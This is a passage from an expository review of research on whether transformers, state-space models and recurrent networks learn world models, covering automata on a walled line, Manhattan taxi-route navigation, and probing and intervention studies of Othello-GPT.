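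Running totals contain enough information to find the last wall without replaying the whole walk. Suppose a walker starts at 1 on a five-position line and is given one left, six rights and two lefts. The first left does nothing, four rights bring it to 5, two more do nothing, and the last two lefts bring it to 3. The simple formula gives 1 + 6 − 3 = 4, which is wrong. The running total of rights minus lefts falls to −1 and then climbs to 5. A climb of four or more takes a walker to the right wall from anywhere on the line, so the walker must have been at 5 when the total peaked. Subtracting the two lefts after the peak gives the correct answer, 3.

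Liu and colleagues then checked whether training finds such solutions. They trained transformers of one to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs and giving the correct state after every input. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind, although training was unstable and many runs did worse. In a network trained on the walled line, one first-layer attention head weighted all earlier calls about equally, and two fourth-layer heads attended to the latest visits to the left and right walls. This resembles the construction, but they describe this analysis as preliminary and do not claim that trained networks implement the constructions in their proofs.

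One of their experiments comes close to pre-training on legal calls. On a walled line of nine positions, they told the network only whether the walker was at a wall, not where it was between the walls. The transformer predicted whether the walker was at a wall with 100% accuracy. As with Vafa, Chang and colleagues' networks, this accuracy doesn't show how well the network separates the positions in the middle.

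Liu and colleagues' transformers did worse on inputs unlike their training data. They failed on unfamiliar counts of 1s, and their accuracy fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training, both when tracking odd and even counts and when matching nested brackets. An LSTM stayed at 100%. Randomly shifting the position labels during training helped the transformers but did not close the gap. They matched the LSTM only when trained to write out each intermediate state and attend mainly to recent tokens, which restores the step-by-step computation but loses the shortcut's speed.

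### Recurrent in form only

Transformers' difficulties with state might suggest using a network that carries a running summary. Mamba belongs to a family called state-space models, which do this in a restricted way. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, write the update as

h_i = A_i h_{i−1} + B_i x_i

Here x_i is the current input, h_i is the summary after that input, and A_i and B_i are matrices (tables of numbers). In S4, an early model of this family, A_i is the same at every step. In Mamba, A_i varies with the input but is diagonal, so it rescales each number in the summary without mixing it with the others.

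These restrictions let a computer process a whole sequence in parallel. Because each update is linear, the computer can calculate the final summary as a single large sum without computing the earlier summaries one by one. Merrill and colleagues prove that the same restrictions keep S4 and Mamba, with a fixed number of layers, inside TC⁰, where earlier work had placed transformers. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, none of these networks can track five objects through arbitrarily many swaps. An ordinary recurrent network can do it with one layer, because it applies a nonlinear function at every step. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) restates the limit for diagonal models and also notes that it depends on an unproven conjecture.

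Merrill and colleagues tested this with three tasks, each with 60 possible states. One is addition on a 60-hour clock, where order does not matter. Order matters in the other two, but only one of them falls outside TC⁰ under the conjecture. A one-layer recurrent network learned all three tasks at every length tested. On both order-dependent tasks, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew longer. The extra layers are theoretically necessary only for the task outside TC⁰. For the other order-dependent task, the networks may be unable to express a fixed-depth solution, or training may fail to find one.

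The limit comes from how A depends on the input. When Merrill and colleagues let every entry of A depend on the input, a single layer learned all three tasks, and the computation could still run largely in parallel.

These theorems do not explain the ranking on the line, because tracking the legal walks takes only a sum, which all five networks can compute. If the theorems explained it, both recurrent networks should score well above the Mamba networks, which should score close to the transformer. But the plain recurrent network's R-IB is almost the same as Mamba's (0.574 against 0.571) and lower than Mamba-2's.

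The experiments fit the ranking somewhat better. On the order-dependent tasks, the transformer never needed fewer layers than S4 or Mamba and often needed more. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, also find that state-space models and transformers have overlapping but distinct strengths, even though the same broad limit applies to both. A running summary may make a consistent position easier to learn, but the theorems cover only what a network could compute, not what it learns. The ranking also fails on Othello, where the pre-trained transformer has the highest R-IB of the five models under the same probe settings.

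### Directions through Manhattan

On a regular grid of streets without obstacles, a model could again track position by counting, now in two directions. In Manhattan, some streets run at an angle, many are one-way, and a step north does not always cover the same distance, so a model has to learn which streets meet where.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues started from records of New York taxi rides in early 2014. The records give only pickup and drop-off points, so the researchers generated the routes on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. They split some real intersections into two or more because the allowed turns there depend on the direction of arrival. Each sequence contains the origin, the destination, a list of compass directions such as north or southeast, and an end marker. Each of the roughly 21 million states combines the current intersection with the destination.

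The researchers built three training sets. The first contains the shortest route for each ride. For the second, "noisy shortest paths", they imitated traffic by randomly lengthening the streets in 50 different ways and finding the shortest routes each time. The third uses random walks along legal streets instead of the taxi records, with the end of each walk listed as its destination. No origin-destination pair appears in both the training and test data.

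| Training routes | Training tokens | Weights in the model | Next-token test | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 120 million | 89 million | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three transformers do well on standard tests of navigation. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of intersections are valid, and the model trained on shortest paths finds the shortest route 97% of the time. The next-token scores round to 1.00, though none is perfect. A linear classifier identifies the current intersection from the last layer's activations 91%, 92% and 99% of the time, in the order of the table. Yet the compression scores mean that in at least half of the states tested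 (at least 90% for the first two models), the transformer accepts some continuation after one route to an intersection but rejects it after another route to the same intersection.

The random-walk model does best. It was also trained on the most data and has about 17 times as many weights as the shortest-path model, but these advantages alone do not seem to explain its lead. The noisy-path model is as large as the random-walk model and was trained on 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-path model, yet it scores no better than the shortest-path model on compression.

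### What a flawless predictor would score

The distinction scores of the first two models are harder to interpret than they look. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give a pointless loop around the block a probability below the 1% threshold, just as a perfect predictor of skilled play would for a legal but terrible move. Its recall would therefore be low even if it had learned every street. Its precision would also be lower, because it would reject many legal turns that are inefficient.

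Compression is a fairer test of the shortest-path model. The shortest route from an intersection to a destination does not depend on where the journey began, so a perfect predictor would continue in the same way after any two histories that share the current intersection and destination. The test is less clearly fair for noisy paths. A route that avoids an avenue suggests that the avenue was slow in that version of the traffic, and a good predictor should use that information later in the route, so its predictions can differ between two histories that reach the same intersection.

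That explanation does not apply to random walks. The next step depends on the current intersection, the destination and the number of steps left, and the test compares histories of equal length. A perfect predictor would treat the two histories alike, so the 0.50 is a real shortfall.

The disagreement between histories may still be small. A pair of histories fails if the model rejects even one turn in any of the 30 sampled continuations, so if each continuation were 50 turns long, the model would have to accept all 1,500 turns. About half of all pairs would then fail if the histories disagreed on one turn in 2,000, spread evenly. In the shortest-path model, Vafa, Chen and colleagues found lower compression at intersections with more two-way streets, which would also make sense if extra choices created more chances to disagree.

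### A map with impossible streets

To illustrate the errors, Vafa, Chen and colleagues drew a street map from each model's routes. They had each model generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Their algorithm keeps every intersection at its real location and follows each route along real streets for as long as it can. When a route takes a turn that does not exist, the algorithm adds a false street in that direction. The false street can end at any intersection within half a mile, and the algorithm picks the one from which the largest number of the following directions work. Each intersection can have at most four outgoing streets, with at most one in any direction.

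The map from the random-walk model contains streets labelled northwest that head east, and long streets that would need flyovers to cross others. Even with false streets allowed, the algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes. The maps for the other two models are also incoherent, and loosening the limits on the number and length of streets did not help.

A few random slips might also produce a messy map, so the researchers added a control. About 20% of the random-walk model's routes in this exercise contained an illegal turn. To match that rate, the researchers took valid routes, changed the direction of one randomly chosen turn in 20% of them, and ran the same algorithm. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors are not like occasional random slips in otherwise correct routes.

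The control is mild, though, because a misprinted turn disturbs only one step and the rest of the route still works from the next intersection. The algorithm can repair it with a short false street between two neighbouring intersections. A program that had a perfect map but sometimes lost track of its position would cause larger errors. After each slip, its directions would be right for some other intersection, and the algorithm would connect that intersection to the actual one with a long false street, like the flyovers in the transformer's map. The drawing therefore cannot show whether the model has the wrong streets or has the right streets but loses track of its position. Either fault would count against a world model in the sense used here, which requires histories to map to the correct state.

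### Detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models could recover from a forced turn. A model generated a route one direction at a time, and at each step the researchers had a fixed chance of replacing its choice with another legal direction. They either picked the replacement at random or used the legal direction the model ranked lowest. No streets closed, and a route to the destination still existed after every detour. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid, with random replacements first and lowest-ranked ones second.

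| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per step | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69, 0.66 | 0.08, 0.06 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52, 0.64 | 0.03, 0.04 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.97, 0.93 | 0.74, 0.51 |

Shortest-path routes average about 38 turns, so a 1% chance of replacing each turn affects at most about 32% of routes. The shortest-path model failed on 31% of routes with random replacements and 34% with lowest-ranked ones, each with a standard error of five points. A single replacement was therefore apparently enough to make the model fail on nearly any route.

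This is strong evidence that the shortest-path model uses more than its current intersection and destination to navigate. Its training data contain no wrong turns, so after a detour its history no longer matches the start of any shortest route between the listed origin and destination. A navigator that used only the current intersection and destination would not be affected, because it would ignore the origin and the earlier turns. Unlike the compression score, this result does not depend on a probability threshold, because the model follows its top choice at each step.

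The random-walk model passes the same test easily. Even when the researchers overrode half its choices at random, 97% of its routes stayed valid, although it fails the compression test in half of all states. Both results can hold if most of its inconsistencies concern unlikely turns, which affect compression whenever their probability crosses 1% but matter little to a route built from top choices. Vafa, Chen and colleagues take it as support for their metrics that the model with the best compression and distinction scores is also the most robust to detours. The support is modest, because there are only three models and they also differ in training data and size. The scores also do not predict the size of the difference, since the random-walk model's compression errors are frequent, yet it was barely affected by detours that stopped the other models completely.

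## Othello: finding the board in the network's activations

On a line without walls, a network can find its position by adding up the moves. Othello requires a more complex method, because one move can change the colour of discs placed much earlier in the game. If a network trained only on move lists represents the board in its activations, it must have learned something about how moves change the board.

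### Why the move list does not show the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then turns over all the discs in such lines. A player who has no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither side can move. The player with more discs wins.

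Discs never leave the board, so the move list shows which squares are occupied, but not the colours of the discs. Suppose D4 and E5 start black and D5 and E4 start white, where letters name rows and numbers name columns. In the two games below, each player makes the same moves, but White's two moves are in a different order.

| Player | First game | D5 afterwards | Second game | D5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
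| Black | C5 | black | C5 | black |
| White | C4 | black | C6 | white |
| Black | E3 | black | E3 | white |
| White | C6 | black | C4 | white |

In the second game, White's move to C6 flips D5 because E4, on the other side of D5, is still white. In the first game, Black's move to E3 has already turned E4 black, so D5 does not flip. As a result, Black can play D6 next in the second game but not in the first.

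Whether a move flips a disc depends on the colours of the discs at that moment, which depend on earlier flips. Othello-GPT has far fewer layers than a game has moves, so it cannot track the colours through a whole game in the obvious way, by updating a board after every move.

Li and colleagues' network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers, and after each layer it has 512 activations for every move so far. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. A version trained on about 112,000 championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time, and an untrained version made them 93.29% of the time.

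### Reading a square

Li and colleagues used probes to look for the board. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts some property of the world, in this case whether a square is black, white or empty. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the 512 activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe first passes the activations through a layer of extra units, which lets it use combinations that no weighted sum can express.

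A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. Many squares are empty for much of a game, so a program that always answers "empty" is right 53% of the time. A flexible probe might also learn to work out some flips from information about the moves in the activations. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights, whose activations carry some information about the moves but which has learned nothing about the game. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

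| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes do only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probes do much better on the trained networks, and their error rate on the untrained one is far above 1.7%, so the probes don't account for the low error on their own. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear form.

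### Changing a square

A probe can be accurate even if the network does not use the information the probe detects. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations (an intervention) and check whether the predicted moves change as they should.

Li and colleagues ran the network on part of a game and decoded the board with the probe. They then chose one square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white on E6. They adjusted the activations for the latest move in small steps until the probe's output for that square matched the new state. They let the network finish its computation from the adjusted activations and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

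Changing a single layer was not enough. In one example, the disc's original colour returned in the next layer, presumably because later layers also draw on activations that had not been changed. So the researchers repeated the change in every layer from the fourth onwards.

For an altered board with N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. On 1,000 boards that could arise in play, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one and so adds two errors, so an average of 0.12 is about one wrong move in every 17 boards.

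They repeated the test with 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can reach. The average was 0.06 errors with intervention and 2.59 without. This result is more telling because no training game contained such a board. A network could not find the legal moves on these boards by matching its input against remembered games, but it could by working them out from the squares, a method that applies to any arrangement of discs.

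Li and colleagues also used interventions to measure how much each square contributes to a predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too. This fits its training data, since strong players consider the whole board when choosing among legal moves.

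### Mine and theirs

The nonlinear form depended on how the researchers had labelled the discs. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network, but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, the best linear probe was 99.6% accurate, up from 75.0% with black and white labels. The nonlinear probe for black and white had reached 98.7%.

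The relative labels suit the game because both players must follow the same rule, which is to enclose the other side's discs. A network that stores discs as "mine" or "theirs" can therefore use the same computations for both colours. Some of Othello-GPT's attention heads also attend only to one player's moves, switching to the other player's at every turn.

A linear probe for black and white fails on such a network because it can only add up weighted clues, and here the meaning of one clue depends on another. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "theirs" and White is to move, so "mine" indicates black on half the turns and white on the other half. A nonlinear probe can account for this reversal.

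The linear form also made interventions much simpler. For each square, the probe gives three directions in activation space, one each for "mine", "yours" and "empty". To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations at every layer. This left 0.10 errors per board, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 with no intervention. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors per board.

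The first linear probes failed to find a simple encoding of the board in Othello-GPT because the researchers had chosen the wrong description of the board. A negative result from a probe may therefore reflect the choice of description rather than the lack of a simple encoding. Nanda and colleagues make a similar point with an imaginary neuron that contains the square of a distance. One can call this a nonlinear encoding of distance or a linear encoding of distance squared, depending on which quantity one considers natural.

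### How much of a probe's score comes from flips

An untrained network is a weak baseline, because its random weights may scramble information that a simple program could extract from the move list. A linear probe that Nanda and colleagues trained on an untrained network scored between 34% and 37%, worse than always answering "empty".

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a more demanding comparison, which places every probe score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the accuracy of the best classifier that has only a chosen set of simple facts about the input. The ceiling is the best accuracy that the full input allows. The distance between them is the headroom, and the useful figure is the share of the headroom that a probe recovers:

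share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg built the floor from facts that don't involve flips, such as whether anyone has played on the square, who did and how many moves ago. These facts in effect describe the board as if no disc were ever flipped. The table compares this floor with new probes on Othello-GPT.

| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | Share | Nonlinear probe | Share |
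|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% | 0.89 | 45% |
| mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% | 0.98 | 92% |

Much of the 0.80 floor, which comes from a program that ignores the central rule of the game, is due to empty squares, which are easy to identify. On occupied squares the floor is only about 0.64, not far above a coin toss.

The linear probe for black and white scores below the floor, which is no evidence that the network has computed any flips. With the relative labels, a linear probe recovers 92% of the headroom, and that part of the score does require information about flips. Consistent with this, adding the network's activations to the simple facts raised a linear classifier's accuracy by 18 percentage points for the relative labels but did not raise it for black and white.

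The 45% for the nonlinear probe probably understates what such a probe can recover with the black and white labels, because Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe reached 98.3% accuracy, which would be about 91% of the headroom if the floor were the same on their positions.

The floor excludes flips completely. Garg notes that a floor with rough rules for guessing flips would be higher and would leave less for the network to account for. A high share therefore shows that the network has information about flips, but not whether it computes them exactly or approximates them well.

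### The same board in other networks

These results all concern one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board with up to 99% accuracy, using a method they describe as unsupervised, and find that the models learned very similar board features. The encoding is therefore unlikely to result only from Othello-GPT's design or its particular training run.

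Another group looked for structure within the encoding. With three labels for each of 64 squares, linear probes give 192 separate directions, and nothing in the method relates the direction for "C4 is mine" to that for "C5 is mine". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that builds all of them from shared parts. It has one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label, and it turns the activations into a table of numbers B. Its score for label c on square s is

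score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

This probe also reached 99% accuracy, using 52 numbers to represent each square and two to represent each label. Its label vectors separate empty squares from occupied ones along one axis and "mine" from "theirs" along another. The square vectors form a curved surface on which the board's rows and columns are visible. When Lee and colleagues used these vectors to change one or more squares, the network's predictions matched the altered board almost without error. Interventions with ordinary linear probes did about as well.

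The shared probe has 56,582 adjustable numbers, compared with 98,304 for the separate ones, but this comparison overstates the saving. A choice among three labels depends only on the differences between their scores, so two scores per square are enough. Any set of 64 linear probes can therefore be written in the shared form if each square's vector has 64 numbers, and the part that reads the activations then needs about 65,500 adjustable numbers. The real saving is modest and comes from using 52 numbers per square instead of 64. The curved surface is more interesting, though it may partly arise because neighbouring squares tend to have related states. Li and colleagues had found a jumbled version of the board's grid even in probes on an untrained network.

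### One network, several sets of rules

If the network really stores the state of each square, it should be able to use the same encoding under different rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested this by training networks of Othello-GPT's size on mixtures of two games. They used ordinary Othello and three variants:

- NoMidFlip has the same rule for legal moves, but a move flips only the two outermost discs in an enclosed line.
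- DelFlank starts from a more open position, allows any move next to one of the player's own discs, and removes enclosed discs instead of flipping them.
- Iago has ordinary Othello's rules but scrambles the tokens, so that the token for one square now stands for another.

The mixed networks' predictions scored at least 0.98 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is the best possible.

The main test used the probe directions for one game to change a disc while the network was predicting moves in the other. This worked nearly as well as using the second game's own directions, even for ordinary Othello and DelFlank, whose directions are only moderately similar (about 0.67, where 1 means identical). The network thus records what is on a square in largely the same way across games, although the rules for changing it differ.

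For Iago, by contrast, the probe directions are almost unrelated to those for ordinary Othello, with a similarity of 0.03, but rotating one set, with a separate rotation for each layer, raises the similarity to 0.98. Rotation can produce a lot of alignment by chance, but the same procedure brings random directions to only 0.68. Chawla and colleagues also fitted a single rotation to the activations of all layers together and applied it at one layer while the network processed an ordinary Othello game. The network then predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly, whichever layer they rotated, except the last. They interpret this as an abstract structure that does not depend on the tokens. But the two sets of directions have almost nothing in common before the rotation, so the result could also mean that the network has two separate representations of the board with the same structure.

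Mixing games also creates an ambiguity that ordinary Othello does not have, because the same opening moves can be legal under both sets of rules but produce different boards. The best prediction then averages over the legal moves on each board, weighted by how probable each game is. Chawla and colleagues report that the network's encoding diverges mainly at the squares where the two games' boards are likely to differ, and that a mechanism in the middle layers determines which game's rules the network applies. They could change which rules it applied to an ambiguous opening by steering that mechanism.

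### How eight layers might compute a board

None of this explains how the network gets from the moves to the board. The general method of Liu and colleagues, which merges moves in pairs, would need only six rounds for a game of 59 moves. But it requires a network whose width grows with the number of states, and Othello has far too many possible boards for that to be practical. The network must use a method more specific to the game.

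Empty squares are the easiest part of the board to identify. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer pass on information about which squares players have used. Partway through that layer, a linear probe can already distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

Colours are harder, and the network seems to work them out gradually. A linear probe that classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" is 90.9% accurate at the first layer and 99.6% accurate near the end. The network also contains a linear record of which discs the latest move flipped. When Nanda and colleagues removed this record for one disc, the predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal if the disc had not flipped. Measured against those legal moves, the predictions averaged 0.49 errors per board, compared with 1.69 without the change.

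Researchers have also identified some of the individual steps. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work that examined single neurons. Roughly speaking, one early neuron shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The label is "theirs" because the other player moves next.

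This rule is a sensible guess. A4 is on the edge of the board, and a legal move there must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs. If B4 and C4, the two squares below it, are occupied, the enclosed line may well run down that column. But the rule ignores the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, so it also applies when the move was legal only because of another line. Other neurons must then correct the mistake. On this account, the network combines many local rules, each tied to particular squares and usually right, instead of using a general procedure for flipping discs. This has become known as the "bag of heuristics" account.

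### Counting the rule-based neurons

Singh and colleagues trained a decision tree for each neuron to find out how many neurons follow rules of this kind. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from up to four yes-or-no tests of the board and the latest move. A typical rule might require one square to be empty, the next to be theirs and the one after that to be mine, which makes a move to the empty square legal.

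In layer 5, counting from 0, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When Singh and colleagues replaced well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed those neurons instead, its accuracy dropped sharply, especially for layers 5 and 6.

They also checked whether the neurons do what the rules describe. For each square, they picked two lines that can make a move there legal and switched off the neurons that respond to one of them. They then measured the move's probability on boards where only that line, or only the other one, was present. The table covers the 48 squares outside the central block of 16.

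| After switching off the neurons for one line | Boards with that line | Boards with the other line |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34% of cases | 8% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% |

The effect is stronger for the right line but far from complete. In about two thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability when the neurons thought to support it were off. The claim of a five- to tenfold stronger effect depends on counting large falls in probability, since the average fall is only twice as large. Singh and colleagues accept that other mechanisms must also be involved. They cite separate research that found circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move without following rules of this kind.

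The trees also receive the true board as input, so they show most about how the network gets from the board to the legal moves and much less about how it gets the board. This matters for the argument about heuristics because local rules can find legal moves exactly. The 60 playable squares have 960 patterns between them, where a pattern is a line of one to six enemy discs that runs from the square to a friendly disc. A move is legal if and only if its square is empty and at least one of its patterns is present. A single layer of 2,048 neurons would have room for one neuron per pattern. Such a layer would look like a bag of rules, even though it would find the legal moves without any guesswork.

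If the model guesses at all, it must do so when computing the colours. There is less evidence about this step. Researchers have traced a few neurons and found that accuracy rises gradually across layers, but these findings do not explain the whole computation.

### Where the network goes wrong

A network that relied on rules of thumb should make mistakes, and make them more often as a game goes on and flips accumulate. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves at each point in 1,000 games. They sorted the illegal moves into those on occupied squares, those that enclose nothing, and those that would have been legal for the other player. The total stays low for most of the game but grows with the number of moves, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

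This looks much worse than an error rate of 0.01% because the error rate counts only the top prediction. That prediction can be legal even when several illegal moves together have a few per cent of the probability.

Nanda and colleagues had already found that their probes became less accurate late in the game, and that from about move 30 the network often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets all 64 squares right. Late in a game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut that hardly uses the colours may be good enough. But interventions on the board after move 30 still worked, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without them, so the network does not rely entirely on such a shortcut.

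Rising errors fit the idea of accumulating rules of thumb, but passes could also account for some of the increase if they are more common late in the game. The move list does not mark passes, so the network has to infer from the moves that the same player has gone twice, and the usual alternation between mine and theirs is shifted by one move from then on. When Garg tested the network, its top prediction was legal 99.94% of the time overall but only 98.67% of the time after a pass. Comparing games with and without passes would help to show whether passes contribute to the increase.

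Cao and colleagues also examined the activations when the input contains an illegal move. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and tell the three kinds of violation apart. A simpler detector, which needs no labelled examples, measures how far the activations shift from one turn to the next and compares the shifts before a move with those from that move onwards. It scored a randomly chosen illegal move higher than a randomly chosen legal one 68% of the time (chance would be 50%). Rewriting the activations first as a combination of a few learned features raised this to about 75% with the best of the eight methods tested.

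It is hard to tell what this implies about the rules the network has learned. Its training data contained no illegal moves, so any illegal move is also an unfamiliar input, which may disturb the activations for reasons unrelated to the rules. The detector scored only about 60% on moves to occupied squares, although these should be the easiest to catch because each one repeats an earlier token.

### Can a bag of rules be a world model?

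The argument against calling this a world model is that the rules are local and approximate. The neuron that responds to A4 doesn't encode a general rule for flipping, and other neurons have to handle the same situation elsewhere on the board. A person who has learned Othello can apply one rule anywhere, even on a larger board. Othello-GPT appears to have learned many special cases, which seems closer to a long list of correlations than to an understanding of the game.

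But the form of the computation is weak evidence for or against a world model, because the definition used here requires a network to map histories to the correct states and leaves open how it does so. A transformer with eight layers must do most of its work in parallel, and the exact shortcuts of Liu and colleagues do not resemble step-by-step play either. Chawla and colleagues use a weaker standard, which requires only an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state, and Othello-GPT easily meets it.

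The local rules also differ from the "surface statistics" that Li and colleagues set out to test for, which would link moves directly to other moves. In Othello-GPT, some rules update a shared record of the squares and others use that record, which is why changing one square in it produces the right legal moves even on boards that cannot occur.

Accuracy is a better reason to doubt that the network has a world model. It would have one, however untidy, if the rules gave the right board after every legal history. But an accuracy of 99.6% per square means an average of one wrong square in every four boards, although some of these errors may be the probe's own. In the championship network, even the nonlinear probe gets about six squares wrong per board. Two histories that reach the same board can trigger different rules and produce different errors, and the network would then treat one state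 as two. Probes are poorly suited to measuring how often this happens because they compare the activations after each history with the true board, not with the activations after another history.

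## Othello and chess: whether models act on the board

If a probe can read the board from a network's activations, the network encodes the board. Researchers have to test the network's behaviour, both in the moves it predicts and in the new tasks it learns, to find out whether it also treats all move sequences that lead to the same board alike. In Othello these tests give conflicting results, and in chess the result depends heavily on the opponent.

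### Two Othello networks on the stricter tests

Vafa, Chen and colleagues applied their compression and distinction metrics to Li and colleagues' two networks, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. They simulated 1,000 random games, picked boards that occurred in at least two of them, and compared each network's predictions after two different move sequences that led to the same board.

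| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The score of 0.98 is hard to achieve by luck, because the 30 sampled continuations run to the end of the game, and the network has to accept well over a thousand moves to pass the test on one pair of routes. But random games rarely reach the same board after the first eight moves or so, so the two routes differ only in the opening. The score is therefore weak evidence of how the network handles long games that take different paths to the same board.

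In Li and colleagues' results, the random-game network was already ahead on both legal moves and nonlinear probes, but by much less than on the newer tests. Vafa, Chen and colleagues are therefore only roughly right to say that the two networks score similarly on the older tests.

The championship network's score of 0.00 probably makes it look worse than it is. The test boards come from random play and seldom arise in tournaments, and the 1% threshold penalizes a network that predicts skilled play, as it did with shortest paths. The detour test doesn't use the threshold. The table gives the share of games that stayed legal when the researchers replaced some of the network's moves with random legal ones (first number) or with the legal moves it ranked lowest (second number).

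| Training games | No detours | 1% chance per move | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 1.00 | 0.66, 0.70 | 0.05, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.00 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.97, 0.99 | 0.97, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.97 |

With a 1% chance of replacement per move, at most 45% of 60-move games contain a replaced move, yet the championship network failed in 34% and 30% of all games. So a single replaced move was usually enough to make it break the rules later. The random-game network's success is less informative because it learned from games in which every legal move was equally likely. A replaced move is an ordinary input for it, so the detours add little to what its next-token score had already shown.

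The comparison also cannot show that random play is the better teacher, because the random-game network trained on nearly 180 times as many games.

### Labels that depend on the order of moves

The inductive bias probe gives much less favourable results for networks trained on legal Othello games. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained the same five kinds of network as in the line experiment on 20 million games. The transformer's top move was legal 99.9% of the time. (The main text of their paper gives about 90% for every network, but the detailed results range from 99.2% to 99.9%.) But after fine-tuning on small sets of boards labelled by coin toss, the pre-trained transformer did no better than an untrained copy.

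| Transformer | R-IB | D-IB | Same label, same board | Same label, different boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 | 85% | 58% |
| Pre-trained | 0.703 | 0.624 | 85% | 69% |
| Follows the true board | 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% |

The last two columns undo the rescaling of the scores, assuming it works as interpreted earlier. Pre-training did not change how often the transformer gave the same label to histories with the same board, but it made the transformer more likely to give the same label to histories with different boards.

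This is hard to reconcile with the compression result, even though the two experiments used different networks. One explanation is that a network can predict moves without discarding the order in which they were played. Its activations may contain both the board and the order, with only the board affecting its predictions of legal moves. Fine-tuning on 100 arbitrary labels can then make the network use the order, so that it assigns different labels to two histories that lead to identical predictions.

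The choice of inputs makes the Othello scores harder to interpret. The inputs are 210 ten-move openings that all lead to the same board, plus their shorter beginnings, 2,100 in total. Vafa, Chang and colleagues argue that because all the openings are rearrangements of one another, a network that detects only rearrangements could not tell different states apart.

That argument applies only to the complete openings, which all share one board. All the differences between boards come from the shorter beginnings, and at least nine in ten pairs with different boards also differ in their number of discs. A learner that recorded which squares were occupied and ignored every flip would therefore have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB above 0.9. It would beat all ten networks on R-IB, and on both scores together, without knowing the central rule of the game. Some pairs are even identical inputs, because 210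 openings can have at most four different first moves.

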